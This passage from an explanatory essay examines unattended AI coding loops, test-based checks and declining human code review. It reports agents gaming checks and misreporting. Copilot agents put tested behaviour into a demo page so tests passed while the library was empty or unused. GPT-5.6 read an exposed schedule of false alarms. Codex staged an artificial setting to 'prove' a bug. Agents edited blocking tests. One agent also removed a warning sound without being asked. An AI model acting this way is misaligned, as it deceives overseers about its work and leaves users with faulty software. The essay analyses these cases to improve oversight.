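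Gao and colleagues also tried the safeguards on 24 bugs in real Python projects. The four models completed so few repairs that the results provide little evidence about whether safeguards help. With one model, six wrong solutions passed the tests, and the loop accepted them as finished.

An agent that must retry each request until its code passes can also get stuck, as happened in many BOBA-Bench projects. The agent then has to skip the request, accept known faults or ask for help.

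### When the reference is incomplete or moves

These corrections all bring the code closer to what the tests check, which may be less than people want. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub's Copilot agent rebuild an interactive table as a library that other programs could reuse. A suite of 222 tests operated the table through a demonstration page. In some runs the agent could run the suite and see which tests failed, but could not see how the tests worked.

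Without the test suite, the agent built real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In the eleven runs where it used the suite, it passed at least 221. But in seven of these, it had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. One of the seven produced no library. In another, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed after the researchers disabled the library's resizing code. In the other four runs, all with Claude Opus 4.7, the library worked and every test passed.

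A loop that kept extending one of the empty libraries would have a perfect test score but almost nothing to build on. *SpecBench* (2026) looks for such gaps by showing the agent tests of single features and hiding tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check grouping and table joins separately, while the hidden ones check both together. If the agent passes many more visible tests than hidden ones, its code satisfies the visible tests better than it satisfies the specification.

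Test coverage can also shrink as a loop runs. Li and colleagues found that agents in long loops wrote few new tests as the work went on. Each added feature then leaves a larger part of the program without tests to catch errors from later edits.

Unreliable tests cause a different problem because they can fail when the code is correct. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, at least one test will fail in about 63% of full suite runs. A loop that requires every test to pass would reject most correct changes, a larger share than in the worst case Cuadron and Gupta tried. Rerunning each failed test once would remove nearly all of these false alarms.

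The most serious problem arises when the agent can change the tests, because the loop then keeps the code close to a moving reference. Suppose the tests shift by 0.5 in a random direction each iteration, on a scale where an uncorrected step of the code is 1. They will typically be 5 away from their original meaning after 100 iterations and 10 away after 400. The code follows them, and every test run passes. If the agent edits tests mainly when they block its changes, the shifts also have a consistent direction, so they add up instead of cancelling.

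Locking the tests permanently doesn't work, because requirements change. In BOBA-Bench's project histories, 65% of the requests came after the developers had replaced or dropped at least one test from an earlier request. In the lkml chain, an agent that couldn't update two outdated tests changed correct code to satisfy them. The loop needs a way to update the tests, but the agent whose work is being tested shouldn't control those updates.

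Storing a hash of the tests at least reveals when someone has changed them. The checking program and its records also need to be out of the agent's reach. Cuadron and Gupta had to repeat their false-alarm experiment because the agent could read the schedule of false alarms from its workspace. In the original run, GPT-5.6 opened at least one of the exposed files in 13–19% of attempts. It left its code unchanged after 11.3% of false alarms in that run, compared with 1.4% once the files were out of reach.

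### When to check

The best time to check a change is before the next one builds on it. Cuadron and Gupta recommend this to users. Pan and colleagues advise running the tests of all earlier tasks after every change, while any fault is still confined to one place.

Running the tests costs little compared with the agents' work. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that a hidden check takes about 17 seconds and $0.001 of computing time, or $0.02 for a whole chain. The agents' work cost an average of $9 to $22 per chain. Their estimate for the checks excludes the cost of writing and maintaining the tests, which is likely to be much larger.

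Delaying checks is particularly wasteful if the loop responds to a failure by restoring a saved version. Suppose 4.5% of requests introduce a fault. A loop that checks after every request discards 4.5% of its work, while one that checks only after every tenth request and then returns to the last saved version discards about 37%, most of it good. Repairing the fault instead could save some of that work, but the repair also needs a full check because repairs often break something else.

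An agent nearly always edits its code after a rejection, so if a reviewing model objects to half of all correct changes, its objections alone shouldn't trigger a repair after every iteration. They are better used to choose which behaviour to test next. Changes to the tests need approval from outside the loop before they take effect, because later runs of the changed tests can't show that the change was a mistake.

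## Unattended projects and the people who review them

People who run agents on real software have no hidden tests, so they build whatever checks they can or go without. Some of them write about the results. Their accounts cover larger codebases and longer runs than most of the experiments, but nearly all come from the person or company that ran the project.

### Code that its owners stopped reading

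Dex Horthy, whose history of the Ralph loop appeared earlier, founded HumanLayer, a company that made tools for supervising coding agents. The company tried running agents with little or no supervision. AI Engineer's profile *Dex Horthy* dates the trial to July 2025 and says that nobody read the code the agents wrote. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, which draws on an interview with Horthy, apparently describes the same trial, but calls it "lightly supervised" and says it lasted three or four months. It adds that the team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover.

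HumanLayer's codebase grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, and part of it was a tangle of four processes that exchanged messages through several different channels. When the agents met a problem they couldn't solve, Horthy had to investigate code he no longer knew. HumanLayer eventually archived the whole codebase.

Horthy's explanation is that agents imitate the code they find, so one poor decision becomes the pattern for the next. A test can confirm that a change fixes today's bug without revealing that two parts of the program have become hard to change separately, and the cost may appear only months later. This is the architectural kind of damage that the controlled experiments on code structure mostly left out. It is also one story about models from mid-2025, and Horthy had a product to sell to people who worried about exactly this. (Factory, a company that sells coding agents, bought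 HumanLayer in November 2026, and Horthy now works there.)

In *The Coming Loop*, Armin Ronacher says he has had little success with loops on code he cares about, and he complains that models favour local defences. Suppose the Pomodoro timer's `stop` command sometimes writes a negative session length to the log, which makes the total in `today` wrong. A local defence makes `today` skip negative entries, but the bad entries stay in the log, so the next command that reads it needs the same defence. Ronacher would rather change `stop` so that it can't write such an entry. He finds that models rarely choose this kind of fix even with a lot of steering, and that they keep guarding against errors that can no longer happen.

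He does use loops for other work, such as moving one of his own programs to another programming language. He also recommends them for speeding up code, scanning for security flaws and exploring ideas. In a translation, the original program serves as the reference state. In most of the other cases the code is disposable, so it doesn't matter much if it decays.

Zechner (2026) argues in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* that the problem with coding agents is how fast they add mistakes. A person can add only a limited number to a codebase in a day, and usually stops to clean up when the code becomes painful to work with. Neither limit applies to a group of agents. By the time the owner notices the problem, the architecture may no longer allow new features, and the agents' tests are no more trustworthy than their code. By this argument, an agent could make fewer mistakes per change than a person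 and still add them faster than anyone could find them.

Zechner also describes how errors can lead to more errors. An agent has to search for the relevant code before it changes something, and it finds a smaller share of that code as the codebase grows. It then duplicates what it missed. If he is right, the growth rate *a* in the random-walk model would rise as the program grows.

Zechner calls his evidence anecdotal. His agreement with Ronacher is also weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be, because Zechner created the agent framework Pi (Willison, 2026) and Ronacher's essay discusses how Pi should develop. Still, neither has an obvious commercial reason to criticize coding agents.

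### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the checks. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates C into machine instructions. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost almost $20,000. Each agent ran in a loop like Ralph's. It claimed a task by writing a lock file, did the work, merged the other agents' changes into its own and released the task. The loop then started a fresh session. No agent managed the others.

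For most of the project, the agents worked through existing compiler test suites and tried to build well-known open-source programs. This approach stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the files compiled with the new compiler were not the source of the fault. If it didn't, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow the search. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files.

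Near the end, the agents began to frequently break existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic tests that a change had to pass before it could enter the shared code. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, builds Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most of the test suites.

Carlini also writes that he tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. He doesn't say how many of these breakages came after the stricter tests. If the tests worked, they kept the faults out of the shared code, and the agents' progress stalled instead.

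The compiler is weaker in areas the tests covered less. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Carlini rates the code as reasonable but far below an expert's, although he had one agent merge duplicate code and another criticise the design. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code as an outsider and was generally impressed, according to Willison.

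No one typed instructions between sessions, but Carlini kept watching for mistakes and shifted his attention from the code to designing new tests that would catch them. He says he is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and about 13 million lines. It follows Andrew Wiles's known argument, so the achievement is that every step has been checked.

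People contributed very little to the text. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents.

The two main ways a codebase goes wrong hardly occur here. An agent can't leave a silent miss inside a proof, because Lean rejects a proof with a gap and no later proof can use it. Adding a theorem doesn't break an old one either, because a theorem stays proved as long as its statement and the results it uses stay the same. In the random-walk model, the check returns the logical error to zero after every step.

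Lean can't check whether a statement means what people intended. For the final theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library. The 29,511 intermediate theorems carried less risk, because no agent could prove one that was false as written. Several agents might waste days trying, though, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. Mistakes in these checks could only waste time, so the reviewing agents had a much easier role than a model that reviews ordinary code, whose mistakes can let faulty code in.

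Even so, the first attempts failed with the same checker in place. Lean kept wrong results out, but the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that stores every statement in a graph showing which theorems depend on which. Agents could look up what remained to prove and search for existing results.

The proof isn't tidy either. Its text is more than five times the size of Mathlib and is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, nevertheless considers such proofs "robust enough to be built upon". His opinion carries some weight because he holds a five-year grant to do the same job by hand, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*. He also says the result reveals nothing new about mathematics.

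Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, so the run was not unattended. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people and publish the plan the agents received at the start.

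The work also revealed 34 notable places where the published proof needed a correction or a different argument. Experts had read and used many of these papers for decades, which shows that careful human readers also miss problems.

Few programs can have a check like this. The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line and will never change, whereas the reference state of most software is partly in people's heads and changes with their needs. Lean also doesn't check how well a proof is written, so that is left to whoever sets the goal. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented a library of 16 million lines that the company had designed to be reused, not only to be correct.

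### Two loops that measure themselves

KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing groups of servers, is closer to ordinary software. Its only maintainer, who describes the project in an account for CNCF, started it in mid-December with two agents running in parallel. After two good weeks, the agents were overwriting earlier design decisions, and one fix would break three other things. The maintainer was soon spending more time reversing changes than reviewing them.

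The project recovered through written instructions and many tests. Four months later, 32 test suites ran every night, the tests covered 91% of the code, and about 81% of proposed changes were accepted. The unreliable drag-and-drop test described earlier was itself faulty because it didn't wait properly for an animation to finish. Rerunning it after each failure would have hidden this, and could also have let intermittent faults in the code through.

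The system also began to choose its own work based on which changes got accepted. Accessibility changes, 62% of which were accepted, got high priority. Changes in a category called "operator" fell to zero priority after 11 were accepted and 129 closed. The maintainer notes that this saved computing time. But an acceptance rate measures what the agents are good at, and users may need changes that the agents are bad at making.

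In another case, a user complained that the dashboard showed a group of servers as healthy while programs on them were failing to start. The system replied before the maintainer had looked, saying this was intended because the tests and documentation defined health that way. The maintainer agreed. But an agent would also defend a mistaken test this way, as the one in the timer example did.

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) addresses that weakness more directly. It describes a loop in which an agent repeatedly tries to use the product as a customer would, reports what fails and repairs it. The tests compare results with something the agent can't invent. For a finance toolkit, for example, the loop carries out a transaction on a copy of the real blockchain and then checks the balances. A fresh evaluator with no knowledge of the code also tests each feature, models from other companies review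 every change, and the loop pauses itself if its quality measures get worse. Roy doesn't trust an agent's tests of its own code, because in one case 38 of them passed while the feature didn't work at all.

Over seven weeks, two systems went through more than 285 iterations and 1,094 accepted changes, and the loop's own regression test detected no regressions. If each change had carried an independent risk of regression, finding none would put that risk below about 0.3%, far under the 8.6% of requests that produced a new failure in BOBA-Bench. But the count includes only regressions that this test can detect. The loop also runs the test before accepting changes, so any changes the test blocked wouldn't appear in the total. Roy is the only author and reports on his own system.

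### What chosen cases can't show

| Project | Length | Main check on changes | Outcome | Who tells the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanLayer's trial | 3–4 months | Little or none | Archived | Its founder, who sold tools for supervising agents |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | Public test suites, GCC | Works on many programs, then stalled | The researcher who ran it, at Claude's maker |
| KubeStellar Console | 4 months | The project's own tests | In use | Its only maintainer |
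| Kitchen Loop | 7 weeks | Real results, other models | No regressions detected | Its author |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Lean | Complete proof | Claude's maker |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Lean | Complete proof | The company that did it |

The projects with better checks did better, which is consistent with the experiments on outside checks. But they also used newer models than HumanLayer did, and some had far more money and staff. Nobody ran the same project with both a strong check and a weak one, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference was due to the checks.

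It also can't show how often such projects succeed. Suppose 100 teams try an unattended loop and 5 succeed. If half of the successful teams write about it but only 5% of the others do, readers would see about seven accounts, and about a third of those would be success stories, even though only 5% of the teams succeeded. Selection can also favor failures, since Horthy had a reason to publish one.

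This problem affects the two proofs less, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checker. The proofs establish that such a run can succeed, regardless of who reports it, but not how many attempts it takes, although Anthropic does mention its failed ones.

Studies of many projects avoid this selection but usually don't cover agents running unattended. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes by five coding agents with changes by people in real projects. On several measures of quality and later upkeep, the agents differed more from each other than from people. Roy summarises a 2025 study by He and colleagues of projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The amount of new code nearly quadrupled in the first month and returned to normal by the third, but warnings from code analysers stayed about 30% higher and complexity about 42% higher. In most such projects,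 a person still requested each change and could have reviewed it.

### How much people still read

On most shared projects, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can examine before it becomes part of the code, but don't have to. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma et al., 2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same public projects. Those by agents often received no review, and agents did much of the reviewing that did occur. In many of the human comments, people told the agent what to do next instead of assessing the code. According to an earlier figure that Roy cites, no person reviewed 90.6% of pull requests by agents.

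These figures probably exaggerate how often changes go unread, because someone who reads a change and approves it without comment leaves no trace of reading it. Roy also cites a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which 75% of professional developers said they read every line an agent writes. Professionals may well be more careful than people working on the average public project, and they may also overstate their care.

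People can review all of an agent's code only if it writes no faster than they can read. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour for eight hours a day. Counting only lines that survived to the end, the C compiler would have needed three full-time reviewers and the Fermat proof almost 500. HumanLayer's codebase grew by 250 to 450 lines a day, which one person could have read in an hour or so. The agents must have written more lines than survived, but it seems the company could have kept up and chose not to.

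Garousi (2026) argues in *Human Oversight and Overload* that agents speed up the writing of code while human attention still limits how much can be reviewed, so beyond some point each additional change takes more time to check than it saved. Garousi bases this on eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar reports by practitioners, and doesn't claim to have measured it. A survey of about 200 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) supports the premise that review capacity is limited. In it, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

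Reviewers also seem to approve agents' pull requests more readily with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of these requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. The rise depended on each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so better models are an unlikely explanation.

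The paper interprets this as habituation, with people coming to approve changes by reflex. The reviewers may instead have learned which changes deserve trust, or how to request changes that agents do well. The typical pull request stayed the same size, but size is a crude measure of difficulty. The study didn't count the faults that experienced reviewers let through, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

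Some evidence points against shallower review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings could be true if people put more work into the changes they discuss but approve more of the rest at a glance.

### What a person notices

*Rasoi* (2026) gives an example of a change that reading can catch. Rasoi draws diagrams of what an agent has changed in a codebase, and its developers watched people use it on their own projects. One participant had asked an agent to make a system "more robust". The diagram showed that the agent had also removed, without being asked, a short sound that warned users of problems. A test suite would catch this only if somebody had written a test for the sound.

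Reading the code also keeps people able to step in. Horthy's difficulty began when the agents got stuck and he no longer understood the code. In the interviews and survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some developers didn't want to automate review fully because it is how they learn what is happening in their product. The survey was inconclusive on whether review now serves this purpose less well, as 43% said it was less effective and 38% disagreed. The study also describes how heavier reviewing tires reviewers, who then review shallowly or skip reviews, leaving problems in the code for later.

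### Reading every change or testing what the program does

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues instead that agents should take over the reviewing. If people can't keep up, it argues, requiring them to approve every change causes delays and only makes the code appear safer. Monperrus argues that agents can now find defects, enforce style and spread knowledge about the code more cheaply than people can.

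Monperrus argues from existing evidence and presents no new data, and the weak point is agents' ability to review code. The reviewing models in BOBA-Bench were right barely more often than chance. But nobody gave human reviewers the same implementations, so the results don't show that people are better. People might also miss most faults that had already got past a careful agent.

Testing provides a better case for not reading the code. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes his ten years at Centaur, a processor design company that didn't review code by default. About 1,000 machines tested the designs day and night with randomly generated inputs, and any test that found a bug stayed in use permanently. By Luu's account, fewer than one significant bug a year reached users. He is therefore comfortable releasing agents' code that nobody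 has read, and he says the method has worked on every kind of software he has tried it on.

To earn that confidence, Centaur employed as many test engineers as designers, and Luu estimates that 55% of all effort went into testing. He also finds that agents write poor tests unless a person directs them, and that whatever the tests don't constrain soon gets worse when agents make hundreds of changes a day. He has not managed to build a loop that keeps improving quality without feedback from people or real use.

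Reviewers also need evidence of the program's behaviour that doesn't come from the agent. Luu once asked Codex to prove that a change had caused a bug, and it produced a convincing video of the program before and after the change. When he tried it by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial setting in which the bug would appear.

The disagreement is about whether people can write checks for everything they care about. They nearly can for a proof. For a compiler, they can specify most of the behaviour, but the design is harder to specify. Horthy doubts that automatic rules and reviewing models will ever capture good design, and argued in August 2026 that engineers still have to read the code. Zechner would limit each day's output to what a person can review, and would write the architecture by hand.

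Many teams that use agents heavily do some of both. Boris Cherny, who said that his job was to write loops, says Anthropic applies style rules, many tests, daily tests with random inputs, automatic reviews and regular refactoring to Claude's code. Without them, he says in a statement that Willison reproduces, the result can be a mess. Anthropic's reviewing agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but can't approve one, according to *Who Approved This?* (2026). Osmani suggests that people read selectively, where automatic checks are weak or a choice will affect how easy the code is to maintain.

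Reviewers with limited attention can reasonably read only part of the work, but it matters which part. If a reviewer reads a random tenth of the changes and notices half of the faults in them, 95% of the faults remain. Tests and specifications are a better place to start, because they are shorter than the code and every later iteration relies on them. In the timer example, someone who read only the expected values in the new tests would have found the mistake in the second iteration.
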